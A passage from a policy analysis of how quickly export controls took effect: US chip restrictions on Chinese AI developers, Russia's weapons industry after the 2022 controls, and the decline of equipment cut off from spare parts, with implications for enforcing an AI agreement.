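| Experiments, training and refinement | 6 to 18 months |
| Testing before release | About 6 weeks for one American model |

The estimates for installation and development are rough published figures. Installation can be faster, and Finke gives an example of a build that took four months. The release figure comes from a blog analysis, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, and the company launched it six weeks later, on 7 April.

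Installing chips and developing a model together take 12 to 30 months. Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 in China until October 2023, so weaker models would be expected between October 2024 and April 2026, and stockpiles would delay them further. If the October 2022 rule had stopped all useful chips at once, weaker models would have appeared between October 2023 and April 2025.

A chip shortage can affect a developer's service to its users much sooner, because the company can use new chips to answer questions as soon as it installs them.

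### Chinese models from 2022 to 2025

The first rule came too late to affect the Chinese models of 2022. Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, trained GLM-130B on 768 of Nvidia's A100 chips between May and July of that year.

In 2023 Baidu released ERNIE Bot and Alibaba released its first Qwen models, while both companies were stockpiling chips. The Financial Times reported in August that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. The first visible damage came in November, when Alibaba cancelled its plan to separate its cloud business and blamed the chip rules.

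DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Alibaba's Qwen3 came out in April 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American models.

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power went into many of these models and combines their test results into a single capability score. Its figures for GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max are the least certain.

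| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | June 2024 | 27 | 130 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | April 2025 | 4.8 | 139 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
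| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Even Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run in the table, used less computing power than GPT-4 did two and a half years earlier. Yet R1 scored about the same as Grok 3 with roughly a ninetieth of the computing power. This is partly because R1 reasons at length, which raises scores with little extra training.

A chip shortage would lead to small training runs, but so would a shortage of money. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out state funding and much of what large companies spend from their own profits, so the real gap is probably smaller. Still, some Chinese developers would have trained smaller models even if Nvidia had been allowed to sell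 them any chip.

### What DeepSeek V3 and R1 show

According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek wrote special software to make up for the H800's slower links to other chips.

R1 needed much less computing because DeepSeek started from V3. The company later reported in Nature that training R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours. Most of these went on two runs, each using 512 H800s, which lasted 198 hours for a trial version and 80 hours for R1.

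DeepSeek hasn't disclosed when it bought its H800s. If it bought them lawfully, it did so before the October 2023 rule and had owned them for at least 14 months when it released V3.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show that a well-run company can train a strong model on about 2,000 chips, so few that export controls would struggle to keep a large country from getting them. Many commentators took the models as proof that the controls had failed. But DeepSeek used a chip that the first rule allowed, so the models don't show how well a complete ban would work.

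The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 don't show that it had enough chips, because they cover only the final training run and leave out earlier research and experiments. A developer with fewer chips can try fewer ideas before it commits to a final run, and the chip-hours don't reflect this. In its paper on V3.2, a model from December 2025, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than its leading rivals because it was trained with less computing power.

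V3 is a discouraging example for an AI agreement, because a ban on chip sales starting on the first of those 57 days would still have come too late.

### What developers say about the shortage

DeepSeek ran short of server capacity soon after R1 became popular, so in February 2025 it stopped accepting new payments from businesses that used its models. A sudden rush of customers could have caused this at any company, so it is weak evidence that chip controls were holding DeepSeek back.

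Later complaints are more specific about training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote huge amounts to next-generation research. In August Dowson Tong, a senior Tencent executive, wrote that a serious shortage of computing power had slowed the company's model training and product development (每日经济新闻's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026)).

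Tong was answering criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI, so he had a reason to blame the chips. But market prices also suggest that computing power was scarce. *腾讯电话会* (李, 2026) reports that Tencent told investors that month it could resell some of its orders for computing power at over 30% more than it had agreed to pay a few months earlier. Strong demand for AI worldwide probably explains part of that rise. Tencent's capital spending had nearly tripled in a year, to 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter, so the company was still getting a lot of equipment, though less than it wanted.

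In November 2026 DeepSeek cut off long conversations for free users, and users noticed daily limits and a cap on input length. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, writes that DeepSeek did this to save scarce computing power.

| Event | Date | Months from October 2022 rule | Months from October 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba cancels its cloud separation | November 2023 | 13 | 1 |
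| First shortage: Liang's complaint about the chip ban | July 2024 | 21 | 9 |
| Report that DeepSeek has delayed a model | August 2025 | 34 | 22 |
| Tencent says the shortage has slowed training | August 2026 | 46 | 34 |
| DeepSeek limits users who don't pay | November 2026 | 49 | 37 |

Liang may have run short of chips some time before he complained in public, so the first shortage could be earlier than the table suggests. The damage has probably not peaked yet. Even the nine months between the second rule and his complaint would use up most of the ten-month hypothetical treaty violation in the first section, and DeepSeek was still able to train V3 afterwards.

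The November 2026 rule on rented chips may work faster, because a company that loses a rented cluster loses chips that are already running and has no stockpile to use up first. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that data centres abroad supply about 30% of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies.

The day before the rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned that it could make a future Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. These are warnings and changed plans, and it is too early for any Chinese developer to have released a weaker model because of the rule.

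### Training on Huawei's chips

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend processors but couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The attempt delayed the model's release, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the finished model.

Huawei's Ascend chips could be used to train large models. In May 2025 the company had described how it trained its own, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of them. But Huawei knows its hardware and software far better than its customers do, so its success doesn't show that they could do the same.

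By June 2026 a team led by Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek's V4 model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training is the shorter stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a huge collection of text. Chinese chips run models well, but training models on them is still difficult, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

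Liang has told investors that training on more Chinese chips is a major priority. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. In late November, an analyst told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Even if the software problems are over, DeepSeek may not get enough of Huawei's Ascend chips for a large training run until late 2027 or 2028.

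### How far behind are Chinese models?

The usual measure of China's lag is how long ago an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

CAISI measures the gap in a similar way. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and fits the results to a formula:

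chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This puts all models on one scale of ability, even as the tests change. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested a gap of only two months. On a widely used set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

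Two months later the gap looked slightly smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, about equal to GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then seemed to bring China very close in July. scaling01 calculated that it was only about one and a half months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but four to five months behind on Epoch AI's scale. scaling01 also estimated that Chinese developers would catch up with Mythos Preview, the best American model of the time, in about nine months if the fastest of them kept up their pace, or in 11 months on the trend for all leading Chinese models.

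| Model or period | Source | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | 4 to 5 |
| Time to match Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | scaling01 | 9 to 11 |

Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking, a skill that its developer's published tests didn't cover. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

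The gap looks far smaller when measured in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. If the best models all score close to full marks, a small percentage gap can represent months of progress.

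In December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) explains that Artificial Analysis had changed the index at the end of October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Most of the apparent jump in the gap therefore came from the change of test, although the harder test is probably the better guide to what the models can do.

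### What a steady gap can hide

Chip controls may have done serious damage even if the gap stays at seven months, because Chinese developers might have closed it with more chips. They have partly made up for the shortage by getting more out of each chip, as V3 and R1 show, and by learning from others. Followers can see which methods worked for American companies and skip the experiments that failed.

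A developer that is behind can also learn from a rival through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts. 祁 cautions that Anthropic ran the investigation itself, that the Chinese companies haven't confirmed all the details, and that nobody outside those companies knows how much distillation helped.

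These methods work much better for catching up than for taking the lead, so controls could keep China from overtaking the United States without ever widening the gap.

If progress speeds up, a constant gap in months can also mean a growing difference in ability. 祁 reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that speed, a delay of seven months covers as much progress as 13 months did earlier. The gap in months also doesn't measure how many people or automated agents each country can serve with its models, so it would miss the effect of DeepSeek's limits on users.

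But a steady gap can also mean that the controls did little. According to The Next Web, Stanford's figures show that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in the 2026 report. Over the same period, Washington tightened its rules twice and Chinese developers used up many of their older chips. Epoch AI finds that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have been only four months behind since January 2026. Anyone who believes the damage was large has to argue that China would otherwise have drawn level or moved ahead, which may be true but can't be proved from the size of the gap.

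### Late, leaky or ineffective?

Supporters of the controls argue that they worked but needed time. The dates fit this fairly well, since the damage falls between October 2024 and April 2026 in the stages at the start of this section, and most of the complaints about training date from 2025 and 2026. The test scores are weaker support, because the gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026.

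Others think the policy was sound but too many chips got through. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for almost 70 clusters like the one that trained V3. Legal access was probably larger. Kok and colleagues report that, before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, projected that Chinese companies would be able to rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad by the end of 2026. That is slightly more computing power than all the Ascends Huawei is expected to make this year.

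Critics say the controls did little harm to China and cost American companies sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang had a commercial interest, and a lower share doesn't show that Chinese developers had enough chips. Huawei would have had to replace the chips Nvidia couldn't sell, but its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

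The evidence so far suggests that the controls delayed Chinese developers but didn't cut off their supply of chips. They were short of chips from 2024, but had enough lawful, rented and smuggled ones to keep following the United States closely. It's much harder to say whether, without the controls, they would be three months behind, level, or still seven months behind.

The new rule on rented chips should help settle this. Rented clusters need no installation, so if developing a model takes 6 to 18 months, the damage should appear between about May 2027 and May 2028. If the gap on private tests hasn't widened by then, and Chinese companies haven't found other chips, the case that the controls do little will be much stronger.

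A wider gap could have causes other than the loss of chips, because American companies have also been making distillation harder since September 2026 and are using their own models to speed up research. Comparing Chinese developers with each other would help to separate these causes. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed to the rule, while Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in data centres at home. The loss of chips is the likely cause if the start-ups fall behind the large companies, but harder distillation or faster American research would be a better explanation if they all fall behind the United States together.

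Comparing prices is a quicker test. As with high-bandwidth memory, a growing gap between the price of computing power inside and outside China would suggest that the controls were having an effect. Tencent's 30% gain on its orders would be much stronger evidence if companies in countries without restrictions had gained nothing on theirs.

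## How long did the 2022 controls take to affect Russia's weapons industry?

Russia's imports of the goods most important to its weapons industry fell by almost half in the five months after the February 2022 controls, but customs records suggest they had recovered by the end of the year. Missile output roughly doubled between 2022 and mid-2023 and kept growing. The controls made components more expensive and may have lowered the quality of some weapons, but the available estimates show no lasting fall in output.

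### A coalition that was ready on the first day

The American controls took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. Exporters needed a licence to send Russia almost anything on the US control list, including chips, computers, telecoms equipment and sensors, and officials were to refuse most applications. The United States also extended its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods, to Russia, with stricter terms for military buyers. The European Union adopted similar controls a day later. Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also joined early, which exempted their companies from the foreign direct product rule.

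The coalition could act this quickly because officials had prepared the measures while Russian troops gathered at the border. The US government had also publicly threatened to impose them for weeks, so Russia had some warning.

Direct trade collapsed almost as fast. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) finds that the EU's exports of embargoed goods fell sharply and immediately. But South Korea and Taiwan, two of the most important producers of microelectronics, still reported meaningful exports of sensitive goods to Russia until early 2023, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026). Even in the fastest case on record, direct sales from some coalition members took about a year to largely stop.

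The coalition later agreed on a list of common high priority items, the goods it considers most important to Russian weapons. The list had 45 types of goods in September 2023 and now has 50. Integrated circuits are at the top. The list also includes computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely.

### How far imports fell

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, gives the most detailed record of the first 20 months. It uses data on individual Russian import transactions to track the high priority items and a wider set of "critical components", which includes car parts.

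| Monthly average | High priority items, $ billion | Critical components, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 to February 2022 | 1.04 | 3.21 |
| October to December 2021 only | 1.59 | 4.31 |
| March to July 2022 | 0.57 | 1.69 |
| August to December 2022 | 1.04 | 2.41 |
| January to October 2023 | 0.93 | 2.29 |

Bilousova and colleagues report that imports of high priority items were only 10% lower in 2023 than before the controls. But their total of $8.77 billion for ten months of 2023 averages $0.88 billion a month, which would make the fall about 15%.

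The base period makes a bigger difference, because it includes the last quarter of 2021, when Russia was buying unusually large amounts in expectation of the controls. Without that quarter, Russia's normal imports were about $0.89 billion a month. On that base, imports of high priority items were back to normal in 2023, while imports of the wider set were still about a fifth below normal.

Russia's early purchases may have covered the whole fall in imports that followed the controls. In the last quarter of 2021, it bought about $2.1 billion more of the high priority items than normal, and from March to July 2022 it bought about $1.6 billion less. This assumes Russia stockpiled the right parts, and some of the increase may have been ordinary year-end demand. But the early buying is even clearer for the most sensitive chips. Russia's imports of these from the Netherlands, its main supplier,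 rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026).

Egorov and colleagues found no such rise in imports of all banned goods together, so Russia seems to have stockpiled mainly what its weapons industry needed. A state planning to break an AI agreement could also stockpile chips and spare parts without changing its overall trade much.

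### Why later studies found a bigger fall

KSE Institute's studies of April and July 2026 seem to contradict its earlier one. In April, Risinger and colleagues found that imports of high-priority items immediately fell to well under half their previous level, then partly recovered by late 2022 because of Chinese supplies. In July, Risinger and Hilgenstock concluded that imports still hadn't returned to their pre-war level.

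The 2026 studies covered a slightly longer list of goods, but differed mainly in their data. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, so they added up the exports to Russia that other countries reported. Those countries have a reason to hide this trade, because it can bring sanctions on their companies. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of Russia's high priority items in 2023, publishes no figures for individual products.

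In October 2026 KSE Institute combined the two kinds of data and revised its conclusion. Its *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) estimates that imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded pre-war levels before declining in 2024. Hong Kong's recorded exports of high priority items to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the true amount may have doubled. The official figures may have missed $5–6 billion of goods from Hong Kong and $6–7 billion from China.

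Nearly all of China's gap was in microelectronics, the only group of goods whose estimated imports have consistently exceeded pre-war levels. Russia also finds these parts the hardest to make itself. Higher prices may explain some of the increase, but the October figures give little support to the idea that Russia has been short of chips for weapons since 2022.

The decline in 2024 is less certain. Unofficial copies of Russian customs records became incomplete after 2023, and The Insider's *Covering their trail* reports that the 2025 records omit 180 categories of high-tech goods. Missing data could explain some of the apparent fall, although the United States was also increasing pressure on Russia's suppliers at the time.

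### Pressure on foreign banks

Secondary sanctions penalise people or companies in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned target. In December 2023, President Biden signed an order allowing the US to impose them on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's weapons industry.

India shows how quickly such a threat can work. Its exports to Russia of one group of high priority items, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, were between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023, then rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about such payments. By September the trade had fallen to $7 million, as Risinger and colleagues report. That was about two months after the warning and nine months after the order that made the threat possible.

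China's exports to Russia fell briefly in spring 2022, well before the December 2023 order. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) suggests that Chinese companies held back to see how the West would respond, then resumed and expanded trade when the penalties they feared didn't come. The order had no immediate effect on the prices that Chinese suppliers charged Russia. By early 2026, China supplied about 58% of Russia's imports.

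Enforcement has also been uneven. The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline* notes that the second Trump administration imposed no new sanctions on Russia in its first nine months. China's exports to Russia then rose by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, according to *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The parties to an AI agreement could get banks to stop payments within weeks only if the banks believed that penalties would follow. Convincing them would be difficult if the violator's main supplier were as large as China, and even more so if the violator were China.

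### What Russia pays

Russia has paid China much more than other customers have for the same types of goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock put the premium on high-priority items at about 300% in 2025, or roughly four times the price other customers paid. But they found that, across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war.

These figures can both be right because they compare Russia's prices with different things. Suppose China sells a part to Russia for $40 and to everyone else for $10, while the average world price is $30. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other customers, but only 33% more than the world price. Russia also buys from other suppliers, some of which charge it little or no premium. And in 2021 it was already paying China more than other customers did, perhaps because it wanted better versions of the goods.

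Measuring changes over time avoids some of these problems. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026) reports a BOFIT study which found that China's prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, and by 9% for other buyers. At those prices, a budget that bought 100 machines in 2021 would buy only 53 in 2024, though Russia increased its budget during the war.

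Machine tools are the clearest example. They are the only group of high priority items for which the July 2026 study found that Russia's imports had grown, but China's premium on them had also reached nearly 300%, so some of the extra spending probably went on higher prices instead of more machines. Russia also kept buying Western machine tools. Its imports of CNC tools from its most important Western suppliers were 33% higher in the first ten months of 2023 than before the controls, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*. In November 2026, *Down the loophole* (Panov, 2026) identified 27 European companies whose subsidiaries were still supplying Russia's weapons industry, in some cases with machine tools.

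### Did weapons output fall?

Nearly all the estimates of missile and drone output come from the Ukrainian government. The table combines figures from Bilousova and colleagues, RBC-Ukraine's *Russia speeding up missile production, intelligence shows growing stockpiles* (2025), CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025), NV's *Intel confirms drop in Russian ballistic missile output*, Terajima's *Russia has capacity to produce over 200 ballistic, cruise missiles per month* (2026), and NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026).

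| Date | Missiles made per month | Long-range drones per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | about 50 | no figure |
| Mid-2023 | about 100 | 246 launched in July |
| End of 2023 | about 115 | 623 launched in December |
| Mid-2025 | up to 195 | about 5,000 launched |
| July 2026 | up to 212 | capacity for 9,000, over half of them decoys |
| October 2026 | over 200 | about 10,000 made |

The figure for 2022 is an average for the year, so it doesn't rule out a temporary fall in output that spring. But by mid-2023, about 16 months after the controls began, monthly output had doubled. Drone output grew even faster, partly because Russia learned to make the Iranian-designed Shahed in its own factories.

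Growth in missile output has been much slower since 2025, and may have stopped. The June 2025 figure of 195 missiles a month covered six types. In July 2026, Russia's capacity for those six types was only 160 a month, and the other 52 in the total of 212 were types that the earlier count left out. The largest share of those 52 was a missile for the S-400 air defence system that Russia now also fires at ground targets.

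But the figures for July 2026 conflict. Ukraine's military intelligence first put Russia's capacity at 60 Kh-101 and 20 Kalibr cruise missiles a month. In August its deputy head, Vadym Skibitskyi, said that Russia had made 87 and 29 in July, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals Russian missile production figures 'exceeding monthly targets'*. These numbers bring the total for the six types back up to 196, almost exactly the level of a year earlier. In November, Ukrainian estimates of ballistic missile output also differed. Terajima's figure is up to 110 a month, while *Russia Produces About 144 Ballistic Missiles a Month* (Safronov, 2026) reports 144. Ukrainian officials have reasons to emphasise both the threat, because they need air defences, and the success of their own attacks on Russian factories.

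Those attacks are also the main explanation offered for the dip. An aviation expert quoted in NV's *Ukrainian intelligence data reveals drop in monthly Russian missile manufacturing* (2026) said they cut production of Iskander ballistic missiles from 60 a month in April to 50 in July. Production had risen to about 65 a month by October, according to h.ua's *Росія нарощує запаси ракет і випускає понад 200 одиниць на місяць* (2026). The fall began four years after the controls and ended within months, so it looks more like bomb damage than a shortage of foreign parts.

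Tank figures are harder to interpret. Russia's defence ministry reported that the army received about 1,500 tanks in 2023, but most were old tanks that factories had taken out of storage and refurbished. Refurbishing a tank requires far fewer foreign parts than building a new one. It also depends on a stock of old tanks that will eventually run out, whatever happens to the controls.

### Parts in recovered weapons

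By January 2024, Ukrainian officials had documented 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons. Coalition companies had made 95% of them, and American companies alone had made 72%. The experts who took the weapons apart saw no clear sign that Russia was replacing advanced Western parts with Chinese or Russian ones.

This doesn't prove that the parts got past the controls, since a missile fired in 2023 could contain a chip that Russia bought in 2020. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of Kh-101 missiles fired at Kyiv in November 2022. Their markings showed that Russia had finished one that summer and another after September. Russia was therefore still making advanced missiles seven months after the controls began, though perhaps with stockpiled chips.

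The dates on the chips are better evidence of leakage. The same organisation examined a North Korean missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv in January 2024. Most of the missile's foreign electronics carried American brands, and some were so recent that North Korea couldn't have assembled the missile before March 2023. Foreign chips had therefore gone from a factory to North Korea and then to the battlefield within about ten months, even though North Korea had been under heavy sanctions for years.

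Russia has continued to get foreign parts for its weapons. *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Ukraine found Japanese components in about 90% of the cruise missiles and drones Russia used in attacks. Most were civilian parts that had come through third countries.

### Signs of lower quality

Russia stopped making the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from aircraft, in April 2026. Skibitskyi said one reason was that it missed its targets by 30 metres or more, whereas an effective missile should land within five to seven metres. h.ua adds that some batches of Kh-101s went back to their factories because of defects. Skibitskyi also said that Russia had raised its output of ballistic missiles partly by simplifying the technical checks at its plants.

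None of these reports traces the faults to inferior parts, and rushed production or poor design could have caused them. The evidence is clearer for some refurbished tanks, which received simpler Russian gun sights in place of ones with French thermal cameras. So the controls probably lowered the quality of at least some equipment, but output counts don't measure how much this reduced Russia's military power.

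### Cars and processors

Russia's car industry suffered damage that its missile industry seems to have avoided. Car output was already more than two thirds lower in March 2022 than a year earlier, and in May it was 97% lower. In June, AvtoVAZ, Russia's largest carmaker, restarted production of its Lada Granta without airbags or anti-lock brakes. Over the whole year, Russia's car output fell by about two thirds, to about 450,000 cars. In 2023 it was still less than half its 2021 level.

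The export controls caused only part of this. Renault, Volkswagen, Toyota and other foreign companies closed or sold their Russian plants, and many would probably have left even if they could have imported every part. The contrast with missiles also reflects the government's priorities. It could tolerate a shortage of new cars, and airlines taking parts from some aircraft to keep others flying.

The dates below run from 24 February 2022, when the American controls took effect. The recovery date for imports comes from transaction records.

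| Series | First shortage | Peak damage | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imports of high priority items | March 2022, within 2 months | March to July 2022, within 6 months | August to December 2022, after 6 to 10 months |
| Cars | March 2022, within 2 months | May 2022, after about 3 months | Not by the end of 2023 |
| Missiles | None visible in yearly figures | None visible | Not applicable |

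Russian processor designers lost their supply even more suddenly. MCST, which designs the Elbrus processors, and Baikal Electronics relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make their best chips, and TSMC stopped supplying Russia within days of the invasion. MCST considered moving production to Mikron, a factory near Moscow, but Mikron's best process was 90 nm, many generations behind the 16 nm process TSMC had used for the newest Elbrus.

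The companies couldn't solve this problem the way the missile makers did. A trader in Hong Kong can buy a standard American chip from many distributors, but a processor made to a Russian company's design is available only from the one factory that makes it. Huawei had the same weakness in 2020. Custom chips from a foreign foundry are therefore one of the few advanced goods that a coalition can deny almost immediately. Russia's weapons industry was largely safe from this because it used standard parts, and a state that wanted to train an AI model could also choose standard chips.

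*Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products* (Chen, 2026) describes a shortage of memory and storage for Russian data centres in October 2026, 56 months after the controls began. Memory was scarce worldwide by then, so the controls can't explain all of the shortage.

### Why missiles need so little of the trade

Russia spent an average of about $206 million a month on semiconductors in the high priority group in the first ten months of 2023. Missiles probably used only a tiny share. If each missile needed 500 foreign chips at an average price of $50 (figures chosen only for illustration), the 115 missiles a month Russia was making in late 2023 would have needed about $2.9 million of chips, or 1.4% of the total. Under those assumptions, imports could fall by 90% and Russia would still have seven times as many chips as its missiles needed, provided they were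 the right types.

The chips a weapon needs are usually easy to find, because weapons designers tend to use ordinary industrial types that manufacturers sell in huge numbers to makers of cars, appliances and factory equipment. In 2023, sellers in China and Hong Kong handled almost 70% of Russia's high-priority imports by value. Export controls can make each purchase slower and more expensive, but they have to stop nearly all of them to leave a missile factory short of chips.

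Russia's imports were also low for only five months, so its stock, which went to weapons factories first, only had to last until the new suppliers were ready. Much of the increase in output then came from things the coalition couldn't restrict, such as a bigger military budget, longer shifts and new factory buildings. Bilousova and colleagues note that Russia had started building many of its new military plants between 2018 and 2021, then sped up construction after the invasion.

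AI chips would be harder to replace than missile parts. A training cluster needs many thousands of expensive chips from a handful of suppliers, so a coalition would have a better chance of noticing large purchases. But a state that already has its cluster needs only a small, steady flow of spare parts, which would be harder to spot and much more like the trade that kept Russia's missile factories running.

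### Would Russia have made more without the controls?

Supporters of the controls reply that output would have grown even faster without them. Russia was expanding its weapons industry as quickly as it could, so rising output doesn't show that the controls did nothing. Russia paid more for its parts, had to rebuild its supply chains and lost access to some of the best Western machines. Egorov and colleagues found that firms which had relied on the banned goods lost revenue.

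This is very likely true to some extent, but it's hard to tell how much difference the controls made. The loss of revenue is an average for firms that imported banned goods, and most of those firms presumably had a lower priority than missile factories. Higher prices would reduce output only if Russia ran short of money before anything else, and in 2026 the factories seem to have been short of rocket fuel instead. Skibitskyi said that Russia could make more ballistic missiles once it stopped making Kinzhals, because this freed up fuel. Extra fuel wouldn't have helped if electronics had been the tightest limit. He also said that suspending production of another missile, the Kh-32, had freed up components as well as money, so parts may still have been scarce for cruise missiles.

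The reply is most convincing for the spring and summer of 2022, when imports were at their lowest and Russia made about half as many missiles a month as it did a year later. Without the controls, the expansion might have started several months sooner. That would have mattered to Ukraine, whose cities and power stations came under heavy missile attack that autumn. But this would have been a delay in growth during a long war, when Russian factories were using up parts every day.

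## How fast does equipment fail without spare parts and servicing?

Installed machines keep working after a cutoff until they fail. Russia's large airlines have lost roughly 4–5% of their working aircraft a year since 2022, and AI chips would probably fail at a similar rate or somewhat faster. Chipmaking machines seem to need their makers' help much sooner, but no government has completely cut off their parts and servicing, so estimates of how long they would last are mostly untested.

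### How a fleet runs down

If the same share of machines fails each year and nobody repairs or replaces them, the number still working after t years is:

K(t) = K0 e^(−at)

K0 is the number at the start and a is the yearly failure rate.

| Yearly failure rate | Left after 10 months | Left after 5 years | Time to lose 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 5.3 years |
| 5% | 96% | 78% | 2.1 years |
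| 10% | 92% | 61% | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 85% | 37% | 6 months |

Spares delay the start of this decline, and owners can slow it by stripping some machines for parts. Suppose an airline has 100 aircraft and 20 of them break down each year, each because of a single part. Without repairs, it loses about 20 aircraft in the first year. If it can strip one broken aircraft for the parts to repair four others, it loses only one aircraft for every five breakdowns, or about four in the first year.

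Taking parts from broken aircraft to repair others works only if different parts break. If the same engine component fails in every aircraft, none can supply a replacement. The supply of good parts also shrinks as the fleet ages.

Postponing maintenance saves parts at first but raises the failure rate later. According to Odessa Journal, airliners need a heavy inspection every 18 months to two years and a deeper one every six to 12 years. An aircraft that had its deeper inspection just before the invasion of Ukraine may not need another until 2028 or later, so a low failure rate in the first few years is a poor guide to the rate in the next few.

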